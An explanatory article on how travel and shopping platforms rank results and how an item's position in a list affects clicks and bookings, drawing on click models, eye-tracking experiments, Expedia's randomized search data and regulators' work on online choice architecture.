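# How the ordering and exposure of options on digital platforms shape consumer choice, and the harms regulators have considered

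## What does a platform decide when it orders options?

Online shops, travel sites, search engines and streaming services offer far more options than anyone could look through, so they use software called recommender systems to predict which items a person will want, then select and order them for display. The resulting order is the ranking. Economists and regulators care about rankings because they affect exposure, the chance that an item appears where a person will notice it. A hotel on the first screen of results has a lot of exposure, but the same hotel would have almost none on page nine, even though a traveller could still find it there.

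When a traveller searches a large travel site for a room in Paris for two people and three nights in May, the site typically gathers candidate rooms, predicts how well each would do, sorts them, adds results that sellers have paid for, and lays out the page. Outsiders can follow these steps fairly closely because engineers at the home-rental site Airbnb publish a good deal about how their search works, and Booking.com and Expedia explain their rankings to customers in general terms.

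### From query to screen

A platform first decides which options to list at all, before anyone searches. Booking.com displays only properties that have a contract with it, according to its customer page *How we work*, last updated in May 2025. A small hotel that takes bookings only by phone will not appear there, however well it would suit the traveller.

The query then narrows the pool by place, dates and number of guests. On Airbnb, that can still leave around a hundred thousand homes in a popular location, according to *Applying Embedding-Based Retrieval to Airbnb Search* (Abdool, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026). A large model can't score that many before the page loads, so Airbnb runs three models in a row, each scoring about a tenth as many homes as the one before.

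The first, the retrieval model, is quick and crude. It turns every home and every query into a vector (a list of numbers), so that the homes likely to suit a search have vectors close to the query's. It then passes on the nearest homes. Airbnb computes the homes' vectors once a day and sorts them into clusters, so each search only has to look in the nearest few.

These shortcuts determine which homes can appear in the results. When Abdool and colleagues replayed real searches, Airbnb's old retrieval method, which gave each home the same score whatever the query, recovered only 40.5% of the homes that the slower second model would have put at the top. The newest version recovered 87%. Clustering can lose more homes. In one test, searching two of 128 clusters found 71% of the homes that a full comparison would have found, and searching 16 found 98%. Travellers can't tell any of this from the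 screen. Expedia does disclose, in *How our sort order works*, that it reserves the right to show a range of properties rather than all of them where a destination has many.

Each remaining option then gets a score, and the company has to decide what that score should predict. Airbnb's score predicts the chance of a booking. *JourneyFormer* (Zha, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how past searches are used to train the model. A home is marked 1 if the guest booked it within the next seven days and 0 if not, and the model learns to give the homes marked 1 the highest scores. Booking.com started with a much simpler formula in 2005, which combined a property's bookings and views with a random number, according to InfoQ's *QCon London 2026* (2026), a report on a talk by the company's engineer Jabez Eliezer Manuel. Today Booking.com lists clicks, bookings, and bookings net of cancellations as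 the three areas where a property must do well, and adds that the commission a property pays can also affect its position. Expedia also considers its own earnings when it orders properties with similar offers. *MERIT* (2025), a model for hotel search on the Chinese travel site Fliggy, combines a measure of hotel quality with the explicit aim of optimising the platform's revenue.

The order can change depending on what the platform chooses to maximize. Suppose one room has a 4% chance of being booked and would earn the platform €15, while another has a 3.5% chance and would earn €20. The first room ranks higher if the platform maximizes bookings, but the second ranks higher if it maximizes expected revenue, which is 70 cents for the second room and 60 cents for the first.

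Sorting looks trivial after that, and mostly it is: highest score first. Haldar, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Rank for Maps at Airbnb*, give the reason in a simplified model. Let a₁ be the share of a searcher's attention that goes to the first position and p₁ the booking probability of the home there, and so on down the list. The chance that the search ends in a booking is then

a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + … + aₙpₙ

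A platform that orders options decides how much attention each one gets, because people pay less attention as they move down a list. The overall chance of a booking is therefore highest when the home most likely to be booked comes first. If two homes have a 4% and a 2% chance of being booked when someone looks at them, and the first position gets 70% of the attention and the second gets 30%, listing the 4% home first gives an overall booking chance of 3.4%, compared with 2.6% for the reverse order.

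Airbnb's last model, however, scores the top homes together. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2025) observe in *Learning to Comparison-Shop* that travellers first skim the results one at a time, then open a few and compare them, often over several days. Their system similarly scores each home alone, then rescores the leading ones in light of the others. A home can therefore move down the page because different rivals are available that week, even if the home itself hasn't changed.

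The results described so far are organic, meaning that the ranking algorithm places them without payment for the placement. Sponsored results are those whose sellers pay for their position through a fee, a bid or a higher commission. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Do Ranking Boosts Harm Consumers and Competition?* (2023) shows that the line between the two is not always clear. Some sellers bid for a reserved slot and pay for each click, as with a traditional advertisement, and their listing appears there whatever its score. Others agree to a higher commission, permanently or for a while, and in return the platform alters the ranking itself by moving them above where the algorithm would have put them.

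Booking.com puts an "Ad" badge on properties that have paid to appear in a particular spot, and a thumbs-up badge on members of its Preferred Partner Program, who pay more commission for a permanent boost in the ranking. In autumn 2020, the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority collected the results of 785 searches on a large travel site and found that 37.1% of hotels had this kind of boost, compared with 85.5% of first-page listings. The boost doesn't explain the whole gap, because hotels with more reviews, a rough sign of popularity, were also more likely to buy one.

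A platform also decides how to lay out the results. The Danish authority's travel site showed 25 results per page, of which a phone screen holds only a few before the traveller scrolls. Expedia may order the same results differently in its app and on its website. Airbnb can show homes as a list or as price pins on a map, and ranking affects bookings differently in each. Randomly shuffling the top results of list searches has reduced Airbnb's bookings by as much as 8%, but when Haldar and colleagues shuffled them for map searches on phones, bookings did not change. The choice that matters on a map is which homes get a pin. The filters beside the results also redirect attention. *Recommending Search Filters To Improve Conversions At Airbnb* (2026) reports that a better choice of suggested filters raised uncancelled bookings by 0.28%.

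Most industrial search engines still filter in stages, but some platforms have begun to merge them. *UniSearch* (2025) describes how the Chinese video company Kuaishou replaced its separate retrieval and ranking stages with a single generative model.

### Lists, rows, feeds and single offers

The Paris search produces search results, a list that answers a query. Booking.com counts this list as a recommender system, the one its customers use most. Its landing page has others, such as the rows titled "Trending destinations" and "Homes guests love", which appear before the visitor has searched for anything. Each title groups the items in its row and gives visitors a reason to look at them.

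A social media feed also needs no query, and it presents posts as a continuous stream. Some systems go further and make the choice for the user. *Recommender Systems and Supplier Competition on Platforms* (Fletcher, Ormosi and Savani, 2023) gives the example of a music service that picks the next song. A single featured offer falls between showing users a list and choosing for them. Where several merchants sell the same product, a shop may attach its main purchase button to one merchant's offer and put the rest behind a link. The disadvantage of ranking second therefore differs a lot across these displays. A hotel ranked second in a list is still visible, while a second merchant's offer takes an extra click to reach and a song ranked second isn't played.

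Most lists open in a default order, which people see unless they choose another way to sort. Booking.com calls its default "Our top picks", and Expedia calls its default for flights "Recommended". The traveller can usually switch to a static order, such as lowest price first, which anyone can check by eye. An algorithmic order mixes many factors, so a platform can include commission without visibly breaking its own rule. MoneySavingExpert (2019), a British consumer site, checked 14 hotel booking sites and found that eight considered commercial factors in their default rankings. Switching doesn't remove those factors entirely. Booking.com, for example, still uses the "top picks" factors to break ties when a customer sorts by something else.

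A platform may also personalise the default order, using what it knows about each person. According to Zha and colleagues, Airbnb's personalised ranking uses up to 80 events from the guest's past seven years, including bookings, cancellations and reviews, and up to 200 homes the guest viewed in the past 21 days. Booking.com lets customers in the European Economic Area turn off personalised recommendations.

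The European Commission's *Consumer market study on online market segmentation through personalised pricing/offers* (2018) sent mystery shoppers to 160 e-commerce sites in eight EU countries and found that 61% of the sites personalised their ranking of offers. The share was 92% for airline tickets, 76% for hotel rooms, 41% for sports shoes and 36% for televisions. The study defined personalisation broadly, counting a site if its order depended on the shopper's past browsing or only on how the shopper had arrived, such as through a price comparison site or on a phone. Personalised prices were much rarer. The shoppers saw price differences in only 6% of comparisons between identical products, and the median difference was below 1.6%.

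A 2021 Danish review found product ranking on 83% of 107 platforms, but it counted ranking of any sort, so its result can't be used to update the Commission's figure.

### Testing one order against another

Platforms compare rankings with A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions and compare what they do. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the version. In one such test, Haldar and colleagues gave 34 million searchers Airbnb's usual map and another 34 million a map without the pins least likely to lead to a booking. The second group made 1.9% more uncancelled bookings, and those who booked had seen 16% fewer results before clicking on the home they chose.

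Booking.com began testing this way in February 2005. InfoQ reports that the company has run more than 1,000 tests in parallel and 150,000 in all, and that fewer than a quarter succeeded. This suggests that even people who work on rankings are poor at guessing which changes will help. The tests typically took two to four weeks, so the company added a faster screening method called interleaving, which mixes the results of competing rankings into one list. Variants that do well in this screening go on to a full A/B test.

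A test of this kind shows only which order scores best on the measure its designers chose. If that measure is bookings, the winning order may or may not leave guests better off. Airbnb also counted trips that guests later rated five stars, and these rose by 2% in the map test. That measure is closer to what a buyer cares about, but it doesn't show whether a cheaper home would have pleased the guest just as well.

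### Online choice architecture

Regulators use the term "online choice architecture" for the design of an online setting in which people choose, including the placement and presentation of options. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces competition and consumer law, treats the term as neutral because design can help people choose or mislead them. The CMA's *Online Choice Architecture* (2022) sorts 21 practices into three groups and marks with an asterisk those that researchers consider usually or always harmful.

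| Choice structure: how options appear | Choice information: what people learn about them | Choice pressure: indirect influence |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults | Drip pricing* | Scarcity and popularity claims |
| Ranking | Reference pricing | Prompts and reminders |
| Partitioned pricing | Framing | Messengers |
| Bundling | Complex language* | Commitment |
| Choice overload and decoys* | Information overload* | Feedback |
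| Sensory manipulation* | | Personalisation |
| Sludge* | | |
| Dark nudge* | | |
| Virtual currencies in gaming | | |
| Forced outcomes* | | |

Ranking, defaults, and choice overload and decoys all belong to choice structure. A default is a setting that applies unless the consumer takes active steps to change it, so a hotel site's default order is both a ranking and a default. Choice overload, in the CMA's list, means offering too many options to compare. A decoy is an option that the designer adds to make another look more attractive. Of these practices, only choice overload and decoys are marked with the asterisk, although the CMA's *Algorithms* (2021) had already listed "unfair ranking and design" among the direct harms to consumers.

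A list has to come in some order, so it would be odd to object to ranking itself. Alphabetical order would reward hotels for their names, and random order would leave travellers to search through thousands of rooms. A good ranking saves much of that search cost, the time and effort of finding and inspecting one more option. It can also reflect knowledge of what people want. When Airbnb showed its ranking engineers pairs of homes and asked which one a guest had booked, the engineers were right 70% of the time and the ranking model was right 88%.

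People can reasonably dispute which order a platform picks and who benefits from it. Manuel described Booking.com's ranking as a balance between "choice and value", "exposure and growth", and "efficiency and revenue". Those aims correspond roughly to the interests of guests, hotels and the company, respectively, and the traveller sees one list that has to serve all three.

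## Why does an item's place in a list affect whether it is chosen?

Hotels at the top of a list usually get more clicks than hotels lower down. This is partly because platforms try to put better hotels first, but an item's share of clicks also changes when researchers move it to a different place in the list. This change is called the position effect, and it has three main explanations.

The simplest explanation is that items lower in a list take more effort to reach. To get to the eighth hotel, a traveller has to scroll past seven others, and many people stop sooner. People online often skim and ignore much of what is on a page, according to the CMA's *Evidence review of Online Choice Architecture and consumer and competition harm* (2022). If effort is the whole explanation, position affects only what people look at. A traveller who has looked properly at two hotels should then choose between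 them on their merits, and position should matter more where lower items are harder to reach.

People may also take a high place as a sign of quality. *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023) separates this from saving effort: a searcher may click the top result because its rank suggests that the source is trustworthy. This inference is often sensible, since most rankings contain some information about quality. People who make this inference would favour the top item even among items they have already seen. The advantage should shrink once they learn that the order is random or know enough to judge the items for themselves.

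An item's place in a list may also make it seem more valuable in itself, much as a vase may look more expensive on a pedestal. If so, the advantage should remain even when people know that the order is arbitrary and have inspected everything on the list.

It matters to buyers which explanation is right. A traveller who stops looking early may miss a better hotel further down the list but can still judge the chosen one correctly, whereas one who relies on the order can choose the worse of two hotels even after seeing both.

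### Two models of clicking

Computer scientists describe this behaviour with click models, formulas that predict clicks from the items on a list and their positions. *CLAX* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) sets out ten click models, most of which build on two older ones.

In the position-based model, a click requires a person to examine a position and then to find the item there attractive. If θₖ is the chance that the person examines position k, and γ is the chance that the item attracts a click once seen, then

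chance of a click = θₖ × γ

Suppose people examine the first position in a list 90% of the time and the fifth 30% of the time, and 20% of those who see a certain hotel click on it. The hotel gets a click from 18% of searchers when it is listed first (90% × 20%) and from 6% when it is listed fifth (30% × 20%), although its appeal hasn't changed. This calculation assumes that the surrounding hotels make no difference. Each term in Airbnb's simplified booking formula is the same kind of product.

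In the cascade model, people read from the top, click on the first item that satisfies them, and stop. An item in position k therefore gets a click only if everything above it has failed to attract one:

chance of a click = (1 − γ₁) × (1 − γ₂) × … × (1 − γₖ₋₁) × γₖ

Now a hotel's chance of a click also depends on which rivals are listed above it. If the same hotel is second, below a rival that attracts half of all searchers, its chance is 50% × 20%, or 10%. Below a rival that attracts only a tenth of them, it is 18%. A platform can therefore reduce a hotel's clicks without moving it, by putting a stronger rival above it.

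In the cascade model, the order of a list affects which item is clicked but not the chance that any item is, because users keep reading until they click or reach the end. That can't be quite right for shopping, since Airbnb lost bookings when it shuffled the top of its lists. Some guests presumably gave up before they reached a home they would have liked.

Craswell and Taylor (2008), in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, tested four hypotheses by changing the order of results on a major search engine and recording how clicks changed. The cascade model best explained the effect of position near the top of the page. Two simpler explanations fitted poorly: that some people click the first result whatever it is, and that attention simply declines with rank.

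The original cascade model allows only one click per list, but researchers have since relaxed it. In the dependent click model, a person who clicks may keep reading the list, with a probability that depends on the clicked item's rank. Another version distinguishes between a listing that looks attractive and a page that satisfies the reader. Hager and colleagues fitted these models to records from the search engines Yandex (Russia) and Baidu (China), including more than a billion search sessions from Baidu alone. On the Yandex data, many of the models predicted clicks about equally well. On part of the Baidu data, a mixture of three models did better than each model alone, which would make sense if people browse differently on different occasions.

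Even enormous click records don't reveal how people read a list, because models with quite different assumptions can fit them almost equally well. The position-based model is still one of the two most widely used for judging new rankings from old clicks, according to *Generalized Position-Based Model*, although it can give badly biased answers when its assumptions fail. *Two-Sided Prioritized Ranking* (Habibi, Khanalizadeh and Ziaeian, 2026) proposes using the fall in attention down a list to test prices. A shop would put the repriced items at the top for some customers and at the bottom for others, so that everyone is offered the same prices but the first group gives more attention to the new ones.

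### When is another look worth the effort?

Neither of the two basic click models explains why people stop where they do. For that, economists often start from a model of sequential search that Martin Weitzman published in 1979. Each option has a value u that the buyer doesn't yet know and can discover by paying a search cost c. The buyer gives each option a reservation value z, which solves

c = E[max(u − z, 0)]

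E is the average over the possible values of u. Suppose a buyer already has an option worth z and is considering another. If the new option turns out to be worth more, the buyer switches and gains u − z. Otherwise the buyer keeps the old one and gains nothing. The right-hand side is the average of those gains, so z is the value at which inspecting the other option is only just worthwhile. The buyer inspects options in order of z, highest first, and stops when the best one found so far is worth more than the z of every remaining option.

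A higher search cost lowers an option's z. Position therefore matters in the model when options lower in the list take more effort to inspect. If the options look alike in the list, the buyer then starts at the top.

In an example with invented numbers, three hotels, A, B and C, look the same in a list. The traveller knows only that each is equally likely to be worth €0, €40 or €50 more than its price. Inspecting a hotel takes effort, which the traveller values at €1 for the hotel in first place, €4 for the second and €6 for the third. The reservation values are then €47, €39 and €36. The second is €39 because a traveller who already has a hotel worth €39 more than its price would gain €11 from inspecting another if it turned out to be worth €50, €1 if it was worth €40 and nothing if it was worth €0. The average gain is €4, which equals the value of the effort.

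Suppose that A is in fact worth €40, B €50 and C nothing.

| Order on the page | What the traveller does | Hotel booked | Value less search cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | Opens A, finds €40, stops | A | €39 |
| B, A, C | Opens B, finds €50, stops | B | €49 |
| C, A, B | Opens C, finds €0, opens A, finds €40, stops | A | €35 |

Swapping A and B changes which hotel the traveller books, although the traveller's tastes stay the same. With €40 in hand, the traveller is reasonable to stop at A, because looking at the second hotel costs €4 and offers a one-in-three chance of gaining €10, or €3.33 on average. The traveller still ends up €10 worse off because of the order.

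The result depends heavily on the search cost. If inspecting the second hotel cost €3 instead of €4, its reservation value would be €41, and the traveller would look past A and book B in either of the first two orders.

Weitzman's model assumes that the buyer knows from the start that every option exists, which is a strong assumption for a list of several hundred hotels. *Heterogeneous Position Effects and the Power of Rankings* (Greminger, 2021) uses a broader model that includes Weitzman's as a special case. At each step, the shopper either scrolls to discover more hotels or opens one already on the screen. The position effect arises because people stop scrolling before they reach the lower hotels. The effect should be larger for attractive hotels, since people mostly ignore unattractive ones even when they discover them. Consistent with this, Greminger found that cheaper hotels gained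 more from a high position in Expedia searches where the site had ordered hotels at random.

Phones offer another test of the effort explanation, because less fits on the screen. Few people look past the results visible when a search page first loads, typically six or seven on a desktop computer and fewer on a phone, according to *Control Search Rankings, Control the World* (2025). In *How Is the Mobile Internet Different?*, Ghose, Goldfarb and Han (2013) compared the two devices on a microblogging service similar to Twitter, using variation in the ranking of posts to isolate the effect of position. Links at the top had a bigger advantage on phones, which they attributed to the greater effort of searching on a phone.

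The evidence is fairly thin. The comparison covered 260 users of one South Korean service, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Internet Killed Distance. Mobile Computing Brought It Back*, and phones have changed since. People also choose when to use a phone, so the difference may come partly from being in a hurry rather than from the small screen. But being in a hurry also makes searching more of a burden, and people have no obvious reason to trust a list's order more on a phone than on a computer. The result therefore supports the effort explanation better than the trust explanation.

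### Secretly reordered search results

To find out whether people trust the order itself, researchers need to know which results people looked at as well as which they clicked. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, recorded the eye movements of Cornell University students as they used Google to answer ten questions, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is. In the first round, the students looked at the top two results about equally often but clicked on the first far more. Attention dropped again after about the sixth result, where the screen ended. Rank made less difference among the results below that point, as would be expected if most of the effort lies in starting to scroll.

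The first result might simply have been better, so the second round changed the order. Software between the students and Google left the results alone for one group, swapped the top two for another and reversed the whole page for a third. None of the students suspected anything. Separate judges, who saw the result summaries without knowing their original order, assessed which looked more relevant. These are the searches in which a student clicked on only one of the top two results:

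| Order | More relevant result | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's | First | 19 | 1 |
| Google's | Second | 5 | 2 |
| Top two swapped | First | 15 | 1 |
| Top two swapped | Second | 10 | 7 |

The students chose the more relevant result 19 times out of 20 when it came first in Google's order, but only twice out of seven when it came second. If only relevance mattered, the two rates would be the same. Joachims and colleagues concluded that the students had substantial trust in Google's ranking.

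The samples were small, with usable eye recordings from only 16 students in the second round. Trust also may not explain all of the difference. In the first round, students who clicked on the top result had looked at the second one beforehand only 57% of the time. When they hadn't, many may have found the top result good enough and stopped looking, as in the cascade model.

The students didn't follow the order blindly, though. When the order of the results was reversed, they looked at more results, and the average rank of those they clicked on moved from 2.66 to 4.03. *In Google we trust*, a 2007 paper by Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, reports that students examined the degraded results more closely but still did less well with them.

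Later click models include this kind of trust directly. *Mixture-Based Correction for Position and Trust Bias in Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (2021) models two ways a click can happen. A person may examine a relevant item and click it, or examine an irrelevant one and click anyway, perhaps because they trust the search engine or the item looks appealing.

*We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, by Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, describes a replication with 25 German students in 2016 that used the same three orders and found less deference to Google. Google's top result got about 80% of first clicks when it was listed first, about 55% when it was second and about 50% when it was last. Position had more influence than relevance on what the students looked at, but much less on what they clicked.

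There are reasons to treat this result with some caution. The students rated relevance themselves after each search, and people may give higher ratings to things they have already chosen. Most of the students were studying library science or a related subject. The questions also had correct answers, which gave the students a reason to keep looking that someone choosing a film may not have.

*Following the Eye-Tracking Evidence* (Kang, de Rijke and Oosterhuis, 2026) analysed recordings of 87 people choosing films from a page like Netflix's, with ten rows sorted by genre. The rows appeared in random order, so films in the top row should have been no more appealing on average than those in the sixth. If position affected only which films people saw, they would have been equally likely to click on a film they had seen in either row. In the second column, however, people clicked on 3.9% of the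 films they had seen in the top row and 1.3% of those in the sixth. The third column showed a smaller gap in the same direction, and the other three visible columns showed no statistically significant difference.

Kang and colleagues compare this to trust in search rankings, but there are other possible reasons. Everyone saw the same 30 screens, so each position held only 30 different films, and the top row may have had more appealing films by chance. People who reached the sixth row had also usually seen many more films, and since they could pick only one per screen, each film had more competition. The test still gives good reason to doubt that the position-based model holds on a page of rows, because the chance of a click after a look seems to depend on more than the film.

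The same recordings also show that the effort of reaching an item depends on more than its distance from the top left corner. When people pressed the arrow at the right of a row to see more films, their attention was highest on the right and fell towards the left, probably because their eyes started near the arrow. This is the reverse of the usual pattern in web search.

None of these experiments can show whether a high place makes an item seem more valuable in itself. A click shows only that someone wants to know more, and both trust and perceived value would produce extra clicks at the top. Purchases are more informative, and researchers can examine them in Expedia's randomly ordered searches. If position affects only which hotels people open, those who open a given hotel should book it equally often wherever it was in the list. If a high place still makes a hotel seem more valuable after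 people have seen its details, those who found it at the top should book it more often.

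## How large is the effect of position?

*The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2016) found that when Expedia listed hotels in its usual order, people who clicked on a hotel near the top were more likely to book it than people who clicked on one further down. This difference disappeared when the order was random. The usual order had put more appealing hotels at the top, which made the effect of position look larger than it was.

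Most records of online behaviour come from rankings like Expedia's usual one, in which the platform puts better-liked items higher. Economists call such a ranking endogenous because it depends partly on the choices that researchers want it to explain. Raw data from it therefore mix the effect of an item's position with the effect of its quality.

An example with invented numbers shows how much raw click data can overstate the effect of position. Suppose 90% of searchers look at the first hotel in a list and 60% look at the second. One hotel gets a click from 20% of the people who look at it, and the other from 10%. If the platform always puts the more attractive hotel first, 18% of searchers click on the first hotel and 6% on the second, so the first place appears to triple a hotel's clicks. If the platform orders the hotels at random, the first place averages 13.5% and the second 9%, so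 the first place actually brings one and a half times as many clicks.

### Separating position from quality

The cleanest way to isolate the effect of position is to show hotels in random order, so that a good hotel is as likely to appear at the bottom as at the top. Over enough searches, the hotels in each position are equally good on average, and any remaining difference in clicks comes from position. But random ordering can reduce bookings, as it did at Airbnb, which gives platforms a reason not to use it for long.

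Swapping a few items disrupts a page less than shuffling all of them. Joachims and colleagues swapped Google's top two results, and a shop could swap two neighbouring products for a random half of its visitors, so that each product appears equally often in each position. But each swap compares only two positions, so a researcher needs many swaps to measure the effect down a whole page.

When researchers can't change the order themselves, as with ads that firms place by auction, they can use regression discontinuity, which compares items just on either side of a cutoff. Google, for example, ranked ads by a score that combined the advertiser's bid with Google's measure of the ad's quality. An ad that scored 50.1 would appear above one that scored 50.0, although the two were practically equal. Researchers can estimate the effect of the higher position by comparing clicks on the upper and lower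 ads across many such pairs.

Kalyanam and Narayanan (2013), in the patent filing *Method and System for Measuring the Effectiveness of Search Advertising*, explain why close contests can be used to measure the effect of position. Advertisers can't see their rivals' scores, so they can't arrange to win narrowly, and chance decides the closest contests. But the method doesn't show what would happen to a clear favourite if a platform moved it down the page, because it measures only close contests.

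### Expedia's random searches

Ursu used records that Expedia released in 2013 for a data-mining competition. They cover 166,036 hotel searches from November 2012 to June 2013, with about 4.5 million listings from 54,877 hotels. In 31% of the searches (roughly 51,500), the hotels appeared in random order.

Ursu first checked that the order was random. The share of searches with a random order stayed constant through the day, and people who saw the random order were planning similar trips to those who saw Expedia's usual order. In the random lists, average hotel quality was about the same at every position. In Expedia's usual order, the hotels near the top had more stars, better reviews and better locations, and were more often running a promotion.

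Even when hotels were listed in random order, those nearer the top got far more clicks. The click rate for hotels in the first five places was 6.2 percentage points higher than for hotels in 21st place or lower. For hotels in places 16 to 20, it was only 0.8 points higher.

The table below converts estimates from Ursu's online appendix to *The Power of Rankings* into odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Each figure compares the odds at one position with the odds at the last position on the page, so 2 means the odds are twice as high. The estimates account for differences in price, stars, reviews and other features. Position 5 is missing because Expedia usually put an advertisement there.

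| Place in the random order | Odds of a click | Odds of a booking | Odds of a booking once opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 5.5 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 1.5 |

The first two columns fall steadily, apart from a tie between the first and second places in bookings. The last column has no such pattern, and none of its figures differs significantly from 1. Those figures are rough because the random searches produced only 3,930 bookings.

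A more precise test combines data from all positions to estimate how the chance of a booking, once someone has opened a hotel, changes with each step down the list. Ursu's estimate is almost exactly zero. Its margin of error rules out a change of more than about 0.4 percentage points over 20 positions, compared with an average of 6.7% of clicks leading to a booking in the random searches. Position clearly affected which hotels people opened, but it had little or no effect on whether they booked a hotel after opening it.

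This counts against the pedestal explanation, that a high place makes a hotel seem more valuable in itself.

Expedia randomised the order of the hotels, but people still chose which ones to open, which weakens the evidence somewhat. Someone who scrolls down to the 20th hotel and opens it may be a keener buyer, or may have seen something especially appealing in the listing. Either would raise the booking rate lower down the list and could hide a small pedestal effect at the top, though a large one would be harder to hide.

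### Why sales can still change a lot

It would be easy to read "no effect once inspected" as "no effect on sales", but people can only book hotels they have opened. A hotel's chance of a booking is

chance of a booking = chance of being opened × chance of a booking once opened

Position can therefore change sales through the first term even if it leaves the second alone.

Greminger (2022), in *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives*, reports that in the same random searches, on average, 4.39% of searchers opened a given hotel and 0.27% booked it. This means about 6.15% of those who opened the hotel went on to book it.

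Moving a hotel from the middle of a 26-hotel list to the top raises its click rate by 1.82 percentage points, according to Greminger's estimates. If 439 out of 10,000 people would click on the hotel in the middle, 621 would click on it at the top. If 6.15% of those who click make a booking in either position, bookings rise from 27 to 38, or by about 41%. Greminger's direct estimate of the increase in bookings is 38%, so the extra clicks can account for the whole gain.

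Most of that gain probably comes from other hotels, since a traveller normally books one room for a trip. So a hotel can gain a great deal from a higher position even if the platform's total sales barely change. Airbnb's loss of up to 8% from shuffling is a loss in total sales, so it doesn't contradict a 38% effect for a single hotel.

### Effort or expectation?

The extra clicks at the top of a list could come from users saving effort or from users trusting the order. Researchers can't tell which by randomizing the list, because users who don't know the order is random may still trust it.

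Ursu tried to separate the two explanations using Expedia's "opaque offers", which advertised a discounted room in an unnamed hotel. The site often placed these offers among the hotels. When one appeared in fifth place, it pushed the fifth hotel down to sixth. Expedia still ranked that hotel fifth, so people had no new reason to think less of it, but they had to go slightly further to reach it.

In the random searches, the fifth hotel's click rate was 1.8 percentage points lower when an opaque offer had pushed it down. Ursu concluded that position affects clicks through search costs. The drop was only weakly significant, though it became somewhat stronger after Ursu allowed for differences between hotels and trips. It also held in searches by people who had clicked below fourth place and were therefore less likely to have left the list by clicking on the offer.

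The drop may reflect more than position, because it is about nine times the average effect of one place (0.19 points). The advertisement may also have drawn attention away from the hotel just below it, or competed with that hotel on price. Opaque offers appeared in about 93% of the random searches, which leaves few searches without one for comparison. In the largest destination, where Ursu could compare the same hotels with and without an offer, the estimate was similar in size but far too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

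Fong, Natan and Pantle (2024), in *Consumer Inferences from Product Rankings*, separated effort from expectation in a laboratory experiment. Participants searched for products with one feature that was visible immediately and another that they could see only by paying a search cost. One group was told that the products were in random order, so any preference it showed for the top should reflect effort. A second group also saw a random order but wasn't told it was random. A third group saw an order that usually put products with a better hidden feature higher, and it wasn't told how the order was chosen either.

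Both effort and expectation mattered. Participants who saw the informative order learned to rely more on position as they went along. In a second experiment, the researchers secretly switched from an informative order to a random one, much as a website does in an A/B test, and people kept favouring the top for several rounds. An analyst who attributed all of that behaviour to effort would have overstated how much effort it took to search further down.

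When Fong and colleagues simulated a platform that moved the products worth least to buyers into the top two places, a model that ignored buyers' expectations predicted a 3.3% loss in consumer welfare. A model that allowed buyers to learn predicted a 0.84% loss. These numbers come from an artificial task, but the reasoning applies to real sites, where people can learn to distrust a bad order but scrolling stays just as tiresome. A short test can therefore correctly measure the effect of a ranking change in the first weeks but give a wrong estimate of its effect after a year.

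### What one place is worth in dollars

Ursu also put the effect into money, using Weitzman's model of search. The cost of inspecting a hotel in position r is

c = exp(k + δr)

where k sets the general level of the cost and δ is roughly the proportion by which it rises with each place. Ursu estimated both from the hotels people opened and booked, along with how strongly people disliked higher prices. Comparing the two turns the cost into dollars.

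In one destination, each step down the list raised the cost of inspecting a hotel by about 0.65%. The implied cost in the middle of the list was around $129, so each step added $0.84. The figures for the other three destinations were $2.19, $2.45 and $5.09, and the average across all four was $2.64. The average in Ursu's 2018 article, also called *The Power of Rankings*, is $1.92.

A cost of well over $100 to open a web page isn't believable. Ursu attributes this estimate to gaps in the data: most searches contained only one click, and the records don't show what people did when they left Expedia. Using only searches with more than one click cut the estimated cost by as much as 89%. Ursu reports that this didn't significantly change the effect of position, but the dollar value of a place depends on both δ and the overall cost, so $1.92 and $2.64 are best read as rough figures. They also don't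 measure how much a hotel could raise its price after moving up a place, because people incur the search cost for each hotel they inspect, including those they don't book.

Earlier studies of hotel searches used data in which the results were not randomly ordered, and most found larger effects than Ursu's. Ursu cites ranges of $7.76 to $35.32 and $2.93 to $18.78, and a single estimate of $6.24. The exception is an estimate of about 25 cents, from a study that could combine several searches by the same person. Endogenous ranking probably explains part of the gap between these figures and Ursu's, but the studies also covered different sites and cities and used different models.

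### What the Expedia records leave out

Every search in the records contains at least one click, and two-thirds end in a booking. These rates are unusually high because Expedia left out searches without a click and deliberately included too many with a booking, especially among searches that showed results in its usual order. In a comparison set that Ursu obtained from another travel site, covering Manhattan hotels in October 2009, only 23% of searches led to a click and 1% to a booking.

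Because the records leave out searches without a click, their click rates are too high, but comparisons between positions are more reliable. If the first hotel gets 200 clicks in 10,000 searches and the tenth gets 80, leaving out the searches without a click raises both click rates, but the first hotel still gets two and a half times as many clicks as the tenth.

Because of these omissions, the records don't show whether the random order made more people give up without clicking on anything. Ursu therefore couldn't measure how many sales Expedia's usual order adds, or calculate exactly how much endogenous ranking exaggerates the position effect.

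The records also cover only the first page of results and exclude people who sorted or filtered them. In the comparison set, 32% of searches involved sorting or filtering, and people looked beyond the first page in about a third. People who sort, filter or look beyond the first page may depend less on the default order than the people in Expedia's records.

### Other hotels, apps and advertisements

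The size of the effect varies. In *Examining the Impact of Ranking on Consumer Behavior and Search Engine Revenue*, Ghose, Ipeirotis and Li (2014) combined about one million sessions on the travel site Travelocity with randomised experiments on a hotel search engine. They found that a low position hurt higher-class hotels more, while hotels with lower customer ratings were more likely to benefit from being at the top. In the Expedia data, by contrast, Greminger found that the hotels with the most general appeal gained most from moving up. The two studies measure appeal differently, so their findings don't strictly conflict, but neither supports assuming that every hotel gains equally from a higher position.

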